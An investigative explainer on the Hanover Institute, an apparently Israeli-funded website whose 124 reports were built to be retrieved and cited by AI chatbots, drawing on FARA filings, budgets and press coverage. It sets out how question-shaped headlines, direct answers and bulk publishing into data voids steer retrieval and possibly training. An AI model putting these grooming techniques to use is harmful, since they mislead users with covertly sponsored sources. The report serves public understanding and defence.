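# The Hanover Institute: an Israeli-funded website built to be quoted by AI chatbots (August 2026)

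## What happened, and how a chatbot comes to quote a website

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a website that presents itself as an American research institute on antisemitism and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Between 6 and 14 August 2026 it published 124 unsigned reports on subjects such as war crimes, genocide and starvation in Gaza. The count comes from a Guardian investigation cited in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Piro, a New York media company, distributed the reports for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency. LaPam worked through Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt arm of the French advertising group Havas. This is on record because the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law, requires anyone doing political or publicity work for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file copies of what they distribute.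 Governments have long paid for favourable writing, but this case drew attention because the reports seemed to be written for chatbots. Nearly every headline was a question that someone might type into a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and within days of the launch Politico reporters found ChatGPT citing the site.

### Timeline

- September 2025: Israel hired Brad Parscale, who had managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign, to run a pro-Israel social media campaign. By the time of Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026), published the following April, the work extended to how AI platforms portray the country.
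- 30 April 2026: Havas Media Germany issued Piro a work order for a "digital storytelling pilot", most of it video. Piro attached the order to Exhibit B, the form on which a foreign agent sets out its agreement with a client, and filed it together with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026), the form that names the client. The order makes no mention of a research institute or of chatbots.
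- 2 June: Piro registered as a foreign agent. In Piro's *Registration Statement* (2026) the company declared that it had not yet distributed anything for LaPam, and where the form asks for a website address it entered "to be determined".
- 20 June: Piro's second invoice from the Havas contract, for two months of work, reached the public file on this date according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*.
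- 6 August: The institute began publishing. Piro filed a first batch of reports with the Justice Department the next day.
- 12 and 13 August: Output peaked. The Jerusalem Post counted more than thirty new reports on each of the two days.
- Mid-August: Politico broke the story. Arab News' *How Israel is trying to shape what AI tells users about Gaza* (2026), which cites documents that Politico had examined, appeared just after midnight on 17 August. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) came at about the same time, with a screenshot of the site from 16 August.
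- Late August: The Guardian published its investigation on 26 August. 404 Media had looked at the site by then, and Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots* drew on both. Wullman's article for the Israeli news site Ynet followed on 27 August.
- 4 September: Piro was still filing. The U.S. Department of Justice lists a submission on this date with the serial number 60.
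- 22 September: Thakker (2026), in *Israel Is Funding AI Chatbot Propaganda*, reported on another site that Israel pays for, IsraelFact.com. It had put out at least 119 articles in a month, again with questions for headlines. Unlike the Hanover Institute it has a blunt notice that Israel pays for it.
- 6 October: +972 Magazine's *Israel's flailing chatbot army* (2026) set the Hanover Institute beside Parscale's work as parts of one Israeli effort to influence chatbots.

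There were fewer separate investigations than articles. Arab News worked from Politico's findings, Wullman from the Guardian's, and Gizmodo from the Guardian's and 404 Media's. Responsible Statecraft and 404 Media did some checking of their own, mainly by running a few of the reports through software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text.

The Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026) is dated 25 June, but +972 Magazine says the site appeared in early August. The piece also has a note saying the institute updated it on 6 August, the day before Piro filed it. Someone may have written it in June and held it back, or the institute may have backdated it to make the site look older. The printed date is not enough to tell.

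### Retrieval

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Its statements about Gaza can come from what it learned before its release or from web pages the chatbot looks up while the user waits. Looking up pages this way is called retrieval, and it works roughly as follows.

Suppose a user asks whether Israel is committing war crimes in Gaza. The chatbot first decides whether to search the web. It often skips the search for a question like the boiling point of water, but usually runs one for a current, disputed topic. It then turns the question into search queries, often several, such as "Gaza war crimes court ruling" and "ICC warrants Israel 2026". A search engine compares the queries with its index, a stored record of the web, and returns a ranked list of pages. The chatbot fetches some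 of those pages and cuts them into passages.

The system then selects from the passages, since there are far more than the model needs. A common method converts the question and each passage into a long list of numbers (a vector), so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A passage's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector *p* and the question's vector *q*, (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. The system adds the best-scoring passages to the model's input alongside the user's question. The model uses these passages, and what it learned in training, to write an answer with citations (links or source names).

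A passage that repeats the user's question and answers it in one sentence is likely to score high on similarity, which could help a Hanover report. Hanover Institute's *Is Israel Committing War Crimes in Gaza?* (2026) uses the user's question as its title and opens with a direct answer, that no court has entered a verdict. AI companies do not publish their full ranking rules, but most systems also weigh other things, such as how well established a site is. The report also competes with courts, UN agencies, newspapers and encyclopedias for a small number of places. It can be left out at any stage, because the chatbot may not search, the index may not contain the page, or the model may read a passage and not use it.

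A chatbot takes seconds to search the web and answer a question, or a few minutes if it does longer research. Before the chatbot can find a new page, a search engine has to discover the page and add it to its index, which can take from hours to weeks. A site's influence ends quickly once a search engine drops it or a chatbot company blocks it, because the next answer has to come from other sources.

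### Training

A website can also reach a chatbot through training data, the text from which a model learns before release. Programs called crawlers copy pages from across the web, and the company building the model removes duplicates, spam and text it judges to be of poor quality. It then has the model predict the remaining text piece by piece. After each batch of predictions, it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. The company then puts the model through further rounds of training and testing before releasing it to the public.

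A single page leaves only a tiny change spread over those numbers, and the model contains no record of which page caused which change. If a phrase from a Hanover report appeared in an answer years later this way, it would have no link, and a reader would have no practical way to trace it. The company also could not simply delete it, as it can with an entry in a search index.

All of this takes months. The training run alone can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or longer, and companies normally finalize most of the text before it starts. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained mainly on text written before September 2021. Later models have had shorter gaps, in some cases only a couple of months. When Politico ran its tests, the oldest Hanover reports had been online for about ten days, and the models answering its questions had finished their main training before that. So the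 citations Politico saw must have come from retrieval. Even if the report dated June had been online since then, it would have been there for less than eight weeks.

CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026), in its account of Politico's story, also distinguishes making some sources more visible to a chatbot's search from retraining the model. The distinction matters less as time passes, because a model released at the end of 2026 or later may well have been trained on the reports. The August citations are not evidence for or against this. Taking the website down would not necessarily keep the reports out of training data, because FARA required Piro to put copies on a US government site, where crawlers may also find them.

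Even if the reports did enter a model's training data, they would be a tiny share of it. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The 124 reports come to perhaps 750,000 tokens, or one part in twenty million. That figure probably understates the risk, though, because a model's answer to a narrow question depends heavily on the texts that deal with that question. Where few good ones exist, a gap researchers call a data void, a hundred similar reports could be a large share of them. Courts, scholars and journalists have written at great length about whether Israel is committing genocide, so that question is not a data void, but some of the institute's more obscure questions may be closer to one. Filtering reduces the risk, however, because a search for duplicates removes reports that repeat the same passages.

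### From search engine optimization to GEO

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the trade of writing and formatting web pages so that AI systems find, use and cite them. Gizmodo calls it a cousin of search engine optimization (SEO), and the two are very similar. SEO developed alongside the web search engines of the 1990s. Site owners worked out which words, headings and incoming links moved a page up the results, because people mostly click on results near the top. Firms soon sold that knowledge as a service, and search companies changed their ranking rules to defeat the crudest tricks.

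GEO uses much of the same technique as SEO, but it aims to get a client's passage among the few that a model retrieves when it writes an answer, rather than to get a person to click on a link. The user may never visit the page. This removes a check on weak sources, because someone looking at ten search results can skip one from an institute they have never heard of. A chatbot merges its sources into one answer, which, as CTech points out, may give more influence to whatever material it happened to retrieve.

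Most GEO has nothing to do with governments. Piro advertises its version to consumer brands as AI Story Optimization, and The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes election campaigns doing similar work. Evidence that somebody built a page for chatbots therefore doesn't show who paid for it or whether it is accurate.

LLM grooming is a narrower and more hostile term. It means publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb or repeat it, and it came into use in 2025 for a network of pro-Russian websites. A company that rewrites one product page to suit ChatGPT is doing GEO but not grooming. Hanover published a hundred-odd reports in nine days arguing one side of disputed questions, which could fairly be called both. Responsible Statecraft and its publisher, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank critical of US military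 policy, are among those that prefer the term "LLM poisoning". That term is best avoided for the events of August because, in computer security, poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from, and the Hanover reports could reach ChatGPT's answers without any model learning from them.

### A citation, a changed answer, a changed mind

Much of the argument over whether the campaign worked runs together claims that need different evidence.

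The easiest claim to establish is that a chatbot cited a page, because a saved copy of the answer with the link in it is enough. Politico got such answers from ChatGPT and from Perplexity, an AI search service, after asking neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* repeats Politico's caution that the citations do not prove that the models trained on the material or that the campaign influenced their answers overall.

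Testing whether a page changed a chatbot's answer requires asking the same question many times with the page available and many times without it, because the wording varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. Counting citations is a poor substitute. ChatGPT could link to a Hanover report for a World Bank figure that it would otherwise have taken from the World Bank, and the answer would be the same. It could also read the institute's point that no court has ruled, adopt that emphasis for the whole reply, and link only to the court. A citation count would then miss the page's effect on the answer.

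An altered answer may not change a reader's mind, because the reader may skim it, distrust it, or have agreed with it already. Testing whether it does takes an experiment that randomly assigns readers to see either the altered answer or an ordinary one, then measures their opinions afterwards and preferably again some weeks later.

The coverage fairly often mixes up these claims. CTech writes that the campaign may already be having an effect, and supports this with Politico's citations. Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026), which deals with Parscale's earlier websites, reports that "it is working". Its evidence is stronger, because the disinformation experts it relies on had reviewed an analysis of both chatbot answers and training data, but that evidence is about what chatbots produce and doesn't measure any effect on readers. Parscale's own team told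 Axios that it was "seeing success" but declined to supply figures. Piro's stated aim does extend to the people who read the answers. Asked on its registration form to describe its political activities for LaPam, the company answered that they might include communications "intended to influence the U.S. public".

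## Who ordered, paid for and made the site, according to the US filings

Most of what outsiders know about who was behind the Hanover Institute comes from public file number 7732, created when Piro registered under FARA.

### What a contractor has to file

A contractor must register within ten days of becoming a foreign agent, and before doing any work as one. The registration statement covers the contractor's owners, plans and clients, whom the law calls "foreign principals". Exhibit B must include a copy of any written contract, which is why Piro's budget is public. Each person who does more than clerical work for the client also files an individual form, such as the *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026) from Piper, one of Piro's two owners. Contractors report later changes, including new contracts, on the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amendment to Registration Statement*.

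FARA has separate rules for informational materials, its name for content that an agent distributes for a foreign client. This includes almost anything written, spoken or filmed, online or off. The agent must label the material and send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours of starting to distribute it.

Israeli officials have looked for ways around these rules before. ZNetwork's *Leaked Israeli Docs Reveal Effort to Evade Foreign Agent Lobbying Law* describes a July 2018 legal memo warning that registering would damage the reputation of American groups that took Israeli funding and direction. Officials proposed setting up a new American nonprofit so that the activities could continue without the scrutiny that comes with registration. Piro did register, which makes its work much easier to trace.

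The unit in charge of FARA belongs to the counterintelligence section of the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to an overview by the US law firm Saul Ewing (2026). The unit can inspect an agent's records and bring civil or criminal cases, but publication of a form does not mean that the unit has verified the answers. Piro's file is the company's own account, which Daniel Rosenberg, its other owner, signed under penalty of perjury. It is strong evidence on points that a company would have little reason to invent, such as having a foreign government as a client, but much weaker on anything Piro chose to describe vaguely.

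### The clients

On the U.S. Department of Justice's form for identifying a client, Piro entered "Havas Media Germany GmbH on behalf of the Israel Government Advertising Agency (LaPam)". It ticked the box for a foreign government and left the questions about private organizations blank. Piro thus treated LaPam as the real client and the German company as a go-between.

Piro also had to list the officials it dealt with, and it named Eran Shayovitch and Guy Getz. The form has room for their titles, but Piro didn't give any, so it is unclear from the filing whether they work at LaPam or elsewhere in the Israeli government.

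Israel's Foreign Ministry first appears in the record with a second work order, in July, which The Jerusalem Post describes as covering a public information initiative on the ministry's behalf. The June documents do not mention the ministry. The second order can be traced from the Foreign Ministry through LaPam and Havas Media Germany to Piro, but the earlier order, from April, can be traced back only as far as LaPam.

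None of this explains why a contract between an Israeli agency and a New York firm went through Frankfurt. LaPam does seem to normally work through a Havas company, though. Targeted Communications Global (2026), another American contractor, amended its registration in June to list its client as LaPam "through Havas Media Group USA LLC". YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) calls Havas Media Germany the prime contractor for a set of Israeli campaigns in the United States, including Parscale's. That article is anonymous and was partly researched and drafted with Anthropic's Claude, so it deserves less weight than the filings, but it is consistent with them. The go-between is also poor evidence of an attempt to hide LaPam, because Piro named LaPam on the forms.

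### The people at Piro

Piro is a small private company that dates from 2010 and lists its business as "Media Company". Rosenberg and Timothy Piper each own half of it and serve as co-presidents, and it has no outside investors or board members. Both owners and a third person, Carlos Cruz, work on the LaPam account. Piro described the work of all three as "strategic communications and media relations services". Piper's form adds only that the work is part-time and that Piper draws a general salary rather than a fee tied to this client.

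The Jerusalem Post reports that Hai Tran registered as a Piro subcontractor on 22 July, with the title "Digital Strategist" and a flat fee of $50,000. The July work order is dated two days earlier and the fee is exactly half its value, so it is reasonable to guess that the order paid for Tran. The Post points out that the filings don't show whether Tran worked on the Hanover Institute specifically.

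There is also no good basis for linking Tran, a digital strategist who arrived just before the site went up, to Res, the American start-up reported to have built and hosted it. The Post's account of Tran's form places Tran only at Piro and does not mention Res. Piro's June registration does not mention Res either, and lists only Havas Media Germany as an outside party that would help prepare or distribute Piro's materials. Piro may have brought in Res later, or it may not have counted hosting a website as that kind of help.

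The U.S. Department of Justice's list of Piro's filings also names Ashira Solomon, who filed an individual form on 19 August, five days after the institute's burst of publishing ended. The form's file name ends in 7. If the department numbers these forms in sequence, as it appears to do with informational materials, Piro's team had already filed six others. Rosenberg, Piper, Cruz and Tran would account for four. The other two could belong to people the press has not mentioned, or be corrected versions of earlier forms.

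### The April order: $900,000, mostly for video

The work order of 30 April has the title "Digital Storytelling Pilot". Havas Media Germany engaged Piro to plan, make and test content for "digital and social media platforms in the United States", with this budget:

| Work | Amount |
|---|---|
| Audience research, messaging, scriptwriting, test design and management of content approval | $190,000 |
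| Creative direction and oversight of video production | $80,000 |
| Video production costs: crew, on-camera talent, locations, equipment, editing, music | $400,000 |
| Launch advice, performance monitoring and final evaluation | $95,000 |
| Advice on digital channels and coordination with the team buying media | $35,000 |
| Outside measurement partner, tracking and analytics | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$900,000** |

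Making and supervising video accounts for $480,000, or 53% of the total. Much of the first line is presumably for video too, since it includes scripts. The rest of the order covers what an advertising agency does around a set of films: studying the audience, producing several versions, testing them and measuring the response. The order has no line for a website or written reports, and the only research it includes is audience research.

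That does not quite rule out a connection with the Hanover Institute. "Content strategy and messaging framework development" is broad enough to cover planning a site like this one. Piro also told the Justice Department in June that it would distribute material through websites, as well as social media and short-form video. So the company already planned to use some kind of website two months before the institute appeared, though this may have been only a page to host the videos.

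The order also doesn't prove that anyone paid $900,000. It sets a price for future work and lists every service date as "TBD", and Havas made the dates subject to "contract execution and client approval". When Piro registered on 2 June, it declared that it had not received or spent any money for the account. It also declared that it had not yet done any work that would require registration. That may explain why it registered more than a month after the date of the order, when the law allows ten days.

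### The July order: $100,000 for "fact-based content"

Piro filed an amendment on 29 July to add another work order from Havas Media Germany, which the Jerusalem Post describes most fully. The order, dated 20 July and titled "Fact-Based Content Initiative", is worth $100,000 in two monthly instalments of $50,000. Piro was to provide strategy, research, editorial development, creative work, production and distribution planning for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects that the client and the Foreign Ministry would choose.

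404 Media differs from the Post in calling both documents invoices, giving 20 June as the filing date of the second, and reporting that Havas paid Piro the $100,000. The April document is headed "Work Order" and covers work that had not begun, so it is not an invoice. The Post's date of 20 July for the second document is more convincing, because it fits with Tran's registration two days later and Piro's amendment a week after that. An order filed on 20 June would leave the July amendment hard to explain, so 404 Media probably got the month wrong. The Post is also right that the filings show what the contracts were worth and not what Havas paid, though some of the money may well have changed hands by now.

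404 Media, unlike the Post, quotes Piro as telling the Justice Department that its activities may include "factual, source-supported informational materials intended to educate the U.S. public". That wording is not in the June forms, where Piro referred more vaguely to communications intended to influence the public. It closely resembles the language of the July order, so it most likely comes from the July amendment. If so, Piro gave the department a new description of its work that fits the Hanover reports well, eight days before the institute began publishing.

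### Which order paid for the reports?

404 Media describes the $900,000 as money "to develop the project", meaning the Hanover Institute. The July order is a better match for that project than the April order, because it covers research and editorial work on factual content about Israel, while the April order is mainly for filming. The timing also fits, as all 124 reports came out within the two months from 20 July to about 20 September.

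The price is at least plausible. If the whole $100,000 had gone on the reports, that would be about $800 each, or roughly 18 cents a word based on Wullman's average length of about 4,500 words. That would have to cover research, writing, charts and the website. A conventional think tank could hardly produce original research at that rate, but a company that used AI to write most of the text could, even if half the money had gone to Tran.

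The main difficulty with this reading is that some of the reports are dated before the order. The report on anti-Zionism is dated 25 June, Hanover Institute's *Which Antisemitic Narratives Are Gaining Search Attention?* (2026) is dated 26 June, and Hanover Institute's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026) is dated 7 July. The last two are also marked as updated on 6 August, and Piro filed them on 7 August.

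If these dates are when the reports first went online, the April order was the only contract on file that could have covered them, and Piro sent copies to the Justice Department at least about a month late. If the pages went online only in August, another contract on file could have covered them, and the copies were not late.

Perhaps the early dates are genuine, and the Foreign Ministry's order greatly expanded an existing, smaller project on antisemitism and turned it towards Israel's conduct. The three reports with early dates are all about antisemitism, and the two on search trends and the Rothschilds present data that the institute says it gathered itself. For the Rothschild report, it put the same 20 questions to ChatGPT and to Reddit's search. Hanover Institute's *Does Israel's Government Promote a Jewish Supremacist Agenda?* (2026), dated 7 August, is about Israel's laws and court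 rulings, which is much closer to what the July order asks for. Four reports out of 124 are too few to show that the project changed in this way.

The July order probably paid for most of the reports, at a cost of no more than $100,000, and the April order may have paid for some of the preparation. The contracts don't support a stronger conclusion. Headlines that put the institute's budget at $900,000 or $1 million almost certainly overstate it, perhaps tenfold.

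### The filings after 14 August

Piro first filed informational materials on 7 August, in a batch of 25. The Justice Department's receipt stamps show that Piro uploaded them in bulk, with number 1 received at 6:13:00 pm and number 21 at 6:13:26 pm. Piro filed more on 11, 13 and 14 August, bringing the numbering to 38.

That is far short of 124, although the institute says it files every report. Wullman, following the Guardian, counts 73 reports on 12 and 13 August alone, but the department lists only two filings made after most of these, on 13 and 14 August. The list doesn't show how many reports each filing contains. Either those two contain dozens of reports each, or Piro had not filed everything by the time the institute stopped.

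After a gap of nine days, Piro filed sixteen more documents on 23 August. Documents 41, 43, 50 and 51 are pages from IsraelFact, the openly Israeli-funded site that Thakker reported on a month later, and the other twelve probably are too. In the list of filings they look like more Hanover reports, because the registrant, client and description are the same. They also have the same disclosure label, which names Piro as distributor for Havas Media Germany and LaPam.

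IsraelFact's *What Does Israel's Nation-State Law Actually Say?* (2026), dated 20 August, is typical. It covers the 2018 law that defines Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people. The page opens with a summary and a table of figures, goes through the main clauses, and ends with more than a dozen short questions and answers. It is fairly candid in places, stating that the law reserves national self-determination in Israel to Jews and contains no clause on equality. It then explains that the courts developed a general rule of equality in other cases and that the Supreme Court upheld the law in 2021. Hanover's 7 August report on "Jewish supremacy" had covered the same law and also noted the missing equality clause in its summary. This overlap and the shared distributor suggest that the two sites drew on the same research, or at least on the same list of topics.

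The other pages deal with narrower points of law:

- *The Ottoman Land Code's Three-Year Rule, and What It Does Not Say* (2026) is about a provision of 1858 on land that its holder leaves uncultivated, part of a code that still underlies land law in the West Bank.
- *What Did Israel's 1950 Absentee Property Law Do to Palestinian Land?* (2026) covers the two statutes that moved the land of absent Palestinians into state hands, and the expropriation of 1.2 million dunams (about 1,200 square kilometres) in 1953.
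- *What Did Israel's Supreme Court Decide in the Elon Moreh Case?* (2026) recounts how the court struck down the seizure of private land for a settlement in 1979, and stresses that it did not rule settlement unlawful in principle.

Few people have written about Article 68 of the Ottoman Land Code for a general audience, so questions about it are probably closer to data voids than the Hanover Institute's best-known questions are.

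The department's list has five more documents, filed between 26 August and 4 September. They are labelled only "Informational Materials", and their entries don't identify the website. IsraelFact is the more likely source, because it was publishing almost daily in that period, while the Hanover Institute had published the last of its 124 reports on 14 August. Thakker describes IsraelFact as part of a $1 million effort, which is the total of the two work orders that other reporters link to the Hanover Institute. If the July order paid for both sites, only part of it went to the Hanover Institute.

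### What the filings leave out

Nothing in the June forms or the April order refers to chatbots, language models or AI search, and neither does the July order as the Post describes it. In a contract with the same Havas office, Parscale's firm, Clock Tower X, promises "GPT framing results on GPT conversations", so that office has been willing to put such an aim in writing. Havas and Piro may have agreed on a similar aim without recording it, or Piro may have chosen the method itself after receiving the order. Evidence that someone designed the Hanover reports for chatbots therefore has to come from the site and from the services that Piro and Res sell.

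The filings also don't name the people who wrote the reports. The institute says it withholds its researchers' names partly because the subject attracts harassment. But FARA has no general exemption for people who want to stay anonymous, and anyone at Piro who did more than clerical work on the reports should have filed a form. The researchers may already be on file under titles such as "Digital Strategist", they may work for another company, or there may have been very few of them because AI did most of the writing. The institute's website also mentions an "original founder", but neither the site nor the filings name this person.

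The institute does not appear in the chain of contracts. 404 Media writes that it "is registered as a foreign agent", but the registrant is Piro. The label on the reports identifies Piro as their distributor, not as their author or the site's builder. It also doesn't show how closely Israeli officials supervised the content. The April order includes money for managing a "content review and approval process", so the client evidently expected to approve what Piro made under that contract. It is unknown whether anyone at LaPam or the Foreign Ministry read a Hanover report before it went online.

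The payment question may be the first of these to get an answer. FARA requires agents to report the money they received and spent in each six-month period within thirty days after it ends. Piro's first period ended at the beginning of December 2026, so its statement is due around the new year. It should show how much of the $1 million Havas had paid by the end of that period and, if Piro itemizes its spending properly, whether any of that money went to Res.

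## How the institute presented itself and explained its unnamed authors

Piro's filings are public, but few people who follow a chatbot's link to a Hanover report will have read them. These readers see a web page that looks like a Washington research organization's, with one small notice about Israel's role at the bottom.

### The site as a visitor saw it

The filings preserve several pages as they looked on 7 August, the day after the site began publishing. One good example, the Hanover Institute's *Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?* (2026), opens with the institute's name and a short menu (Research, Methodology, About), followed by the date, the headline question, a brief answer and a row of topic tags. It then presents key findings, several sections with charts, a discussion of methods and limitations, a conclusion, frequently asked questions and eleven sources. The text refers throughout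 to "the Institute", as though a permanent staff had produced it.

The site describes its subject as the "inputs fueling antisemitism in the United States" and says its reports take no policy positions. Only one of the seven topics on its menu on 7 August, "Israel & Anti-Zionism", mentioned Israel. Yet nearly all the reports were about Israel and Palestine. Responsible Statecraft later wrote that all of them were, but an explainer dated 25 June was about whether language models are biased against racial, ethnic and religious groups. The site seems to have been designed for a broader project on antisemitism than the one it hosted in August. One possible explanation is that the Foreign Ministry's order in July changed the project's direction.

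According to The Jerusalem Post, the institute describes its work as content analysis and "computational social science", and promises the data and methodology behind each finding. It also claims that the research it cites is peer-reviewed and academic. This is accurate for its report on anti-Zionism, which cites ten peer-reviewed papers and a university poll, but not for the site as a whole, where Responsible Statecraft found frequent citations of the Israeli military and the Foreign Ministry.

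The About page also has a story about the institute's founder, which 404 Media reproduces. At the age of ten, he asked his grandmother's husband about the numbers tattooed on his arm and learned that the man had survived Auschwitz. The institute says it does not offer this as a credential, but the story gives readers a personal motive for work that a government had ordered. The motive could be real, since someone with that family history may well have proposed the project or taken the contract. However, the institute does not name the founder, so outsiders cannot check the story.

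### What was missing

Wullman, drawing on the Guardian's investigation, reports that the institute is apparently not a legal entity in any jurisdiction. The site lists no physical address or employees. Its terms of use place it under the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established", without identifying the state.

The institute may be registered as a company even if a search doesn't find it, because the United States has no single national register and a search of the fifty state registers can miss a business that trades under another name. The institute could settle the matter by naming the state where it is registered, most naturally in its terms of use.

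Piro is much easier to find. The NYS Department of State's *Entity Information* (2026), a printout from the state's company register that Piro attached to its registration, lists Piro as an active New York corporation. The data on the printout is a decade old, but Piro also gave the Justice Department a current address on Fifth Avenue. "Hanover Institute" is most likely just a name for a website that Piro runs for its client.

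That is not in itself illegal, but it removes information that readers could normally get. Most American think tanks are nonprofit corporations that file a public tax return each year, Form 990, listing their directors, best-paid staff and income. A brand with no legal existence files no such return, and it cannot sign a contract, be sued or own the copyright that the site claims for "The Hanover Institute for Public Policy". Someone harmed by a false statement in a report would have to pursue Piro or find out who wrote it.

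### The reasons for leaving out names

On its About page, as quoted by 404 Media, the institute calls unsigned reports "the convention at institutional publishers". It argues that a finding should be judged by its sources, not by the reputation of whoever assembled it, and that the subject attracts harassment. It also says the work is not anonymous in the sense that matters, because the label on every page names the registrant, Piro, and the reports are on file at the Justice Department.

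The point about convention is partly true. The Economist leaves most of its articles unsigned, and UN agencies publish many reports under the agency's name alone. But these organizations have public leaders, known addresses and long records by which readers can judge them. American think tanks, which the Hanover Institute resembles much more closely, usually put authors' names on their research.

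The argument about sources is strongest when a report repeats a published number, such as a World Bank figure, which is the same whoever copies it. Even then, 404 Media found that the reports cite real sources without linking to them, which makes them harder to check. Authors also decide which studies to include and what those studies mean. In the anti-Zionism report, the institute marks six of the eleven sources "abstract-sourced", which presumably means that the writer worked from the abstract and not the full paper. One of the six is the source for the claim, in the report's opening answer, that a model based on conspiracy beliefs accounts for over 55% of the variation in anti-Israel attitudes. The institute deserves some credit for marking these sources, but readers still have to trust that an unknown person, or a program, understood a statistical study from its abstract.

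The argument fails for the institute's own research, because the institute is the source. In a report on an antisemitic trope, the Hanover Institute (2026) examined 123 top search results for 14 questions and concluded that 95% corrected the trope. Only 60 results, or 49%, called it a myth. The institute also counted as corrections another 57 that answered the literal question with a fact. Counting them is defensible, but it nearly doubles the headline figure. The institute identifies the source only as a first-party "Hanover Institute study".

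Other findings depend on similar decisions. In its report on the Rothschilds, the Hanover Institute found that ChatGPT refuted the conspiracy theory every time, while on Reddit, affirmations outnumbered refutations about seven to one. Responsible Statecraft describes another study, in which the institute judged that 19 of the 36 most-watched explainer videos on Israel and Gaza contained contested claims, most of them in line with the Palestinian narrative. That result depends on what the institute counted as "contested". In academic work of this kind, two or more people usually classify the same items separately and report how often they agreed. They are also named, so readers can look for expertise or a conflict of interest, and they risk their reputations if they make mistakes, which unnamed authors do not.

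Harassment is a better reason, since people who write publicly about Israel and the Palestinians, on either side, do receive threats and face campaigns to get them fired. A junior researcher might reasonably ask to remain anonymous. But the institute could describe its researchers' qualifications without their names, or find a director or outside reviewer willing to be named. Rosenberg, Piper and Cruz are already on the public record as working on the account.

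Harassment also does not explain why the institute had no legal entity. A company can register without naming its researchers and can use a commercial agent's address. Some states, including Delaware, do not require the owners' names in the founding document. Registration would not have exposed anyone, so more likely there was no separate organization to register.

The institute is right that Piro's name makes the work less anonymous than a covert campaign. But Piro registered as the distributor, and FARA requires it to disclose its work to the U.S. Justice Department, not to get the facts right. The institute also claims that every report is on file, which is doubtful given how few documents the department lists. Neither Piro nor the institute responded to 404 Media. Novara Media's *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) notes that the institute and Havas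 did not respond to Politico, although Rosenberg did.

AIthropology Lab's Hebrew essay *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026), roughly "producing the source in order to produce the answer", distinguishes openness about funding from the ability to trace how someone arrived at a finding. The institute is fairly open about its funding but offers little that would let readers trace how it reached its findings.

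### What the institute says about its funding

The institute calls itself government-funded. According to The Jerusalem Post, this funding and Piro's registration are why it declines to call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". It asks readers to judge the work by its sourcing and method instead. This disclosure is unusually frank for a site of this kind, but it does not appear in the reports themselves.

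The wording of these pages seems to have changed during August. Malouf's *Why is Havas Working On Unethical PR for the Israeli Government?* quotes at length from Politico's story of 14 August, in which the unidentified founder traces the work "to a moment in childhood". 404 Media later quoted a version that calls him the "original founder" and places the moment in "his own childhood". Either the institute rewrote the passage or the site told the story in two places. 404 Media also quotes a defence of anonymity that ends by insisting the missing names are "not an oversight". This sounds like a reply to critics, so the defence may have been written after Politico's story.

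It is also unclear when the institute published its funding page. The footer of 7 August linked to pages called About, Mission & Standards, and Contact, but not to a funding page. AIthropology Lab was citing one by 2 September. The institute may have added it between those dates, or visitors may always have been able to reach it from the About page. The label naming LaPam was there on 7 August, a week before Politico's story, so press coverage did not force the institute to disclose Israel's role, though it may have prompted the institute to say more.

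AIthropology Lab reports that the institute also claims on its funding page that the funder does not choose topics, examine drafts or approve conclusions before publication. This comes close to a definition of editorial independence, although the institute will not call itself independent.

The institute's claim about topics is hard to reconcile with the July work order, which gave the client and the Foreign Ministry a say in the subjects. The claim could still be true in a narrow sense if the ministry named a few broad subjects and left Piro to choose the questions, or if it never used its right.

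The claim about drafts is more plausible, if only because there was so much to read. The reports of 12 and 13 August alone came to almost 354,000 words, about 24 hours of reading at an ordinary pace. But officials may have had weeks to read them before publication, and could have approved a list of headlines and a few samples without reading the rest.

At least one Hanover report departs from the Israeli government's line. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has blamed foreign donations to American universities for hostility to Jews and Israel, but Responsible Statecraft found a Hanover report that calls foreign funding a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents. This is modest evidence that nobody was checking every conclusion against official positions. But a sponsor who wants a site to look credible might accept a few departures, and a contractor on a two-month order has reason to please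 the client even without instructions. Piro's records of its dealings with the client, which FARA requires it to keep, could probably settle the question, but they are not public.

### Is "fake think tank" fair?

Responsible Statecraft calls the institute a "fake think tank", citing the missing bylines and the notice at the foot of the page. It quotes Alice Lee, an analyst at the disinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, who calls the site "a perfect mimicry" of a credible American think tank, down to its generic name, layout and red, white and blue colours. *Incident 1659*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, uses the milder "purported" because reporters had found no established think tank behind the name.

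Malouf, a public relations consultant, goes further and calls the site a clear deception that breaks the ethical codes of the profession's trade bodies. The rules Malouf cites cover misinformation, fake quotes and skewed data, so the charge depends on whether the reports mislead, not on whether the institute exists. A more relevant rule from the Public Relations Society of America is that members should reveal the sponsors of the causes they represent, which Piro did in small print.

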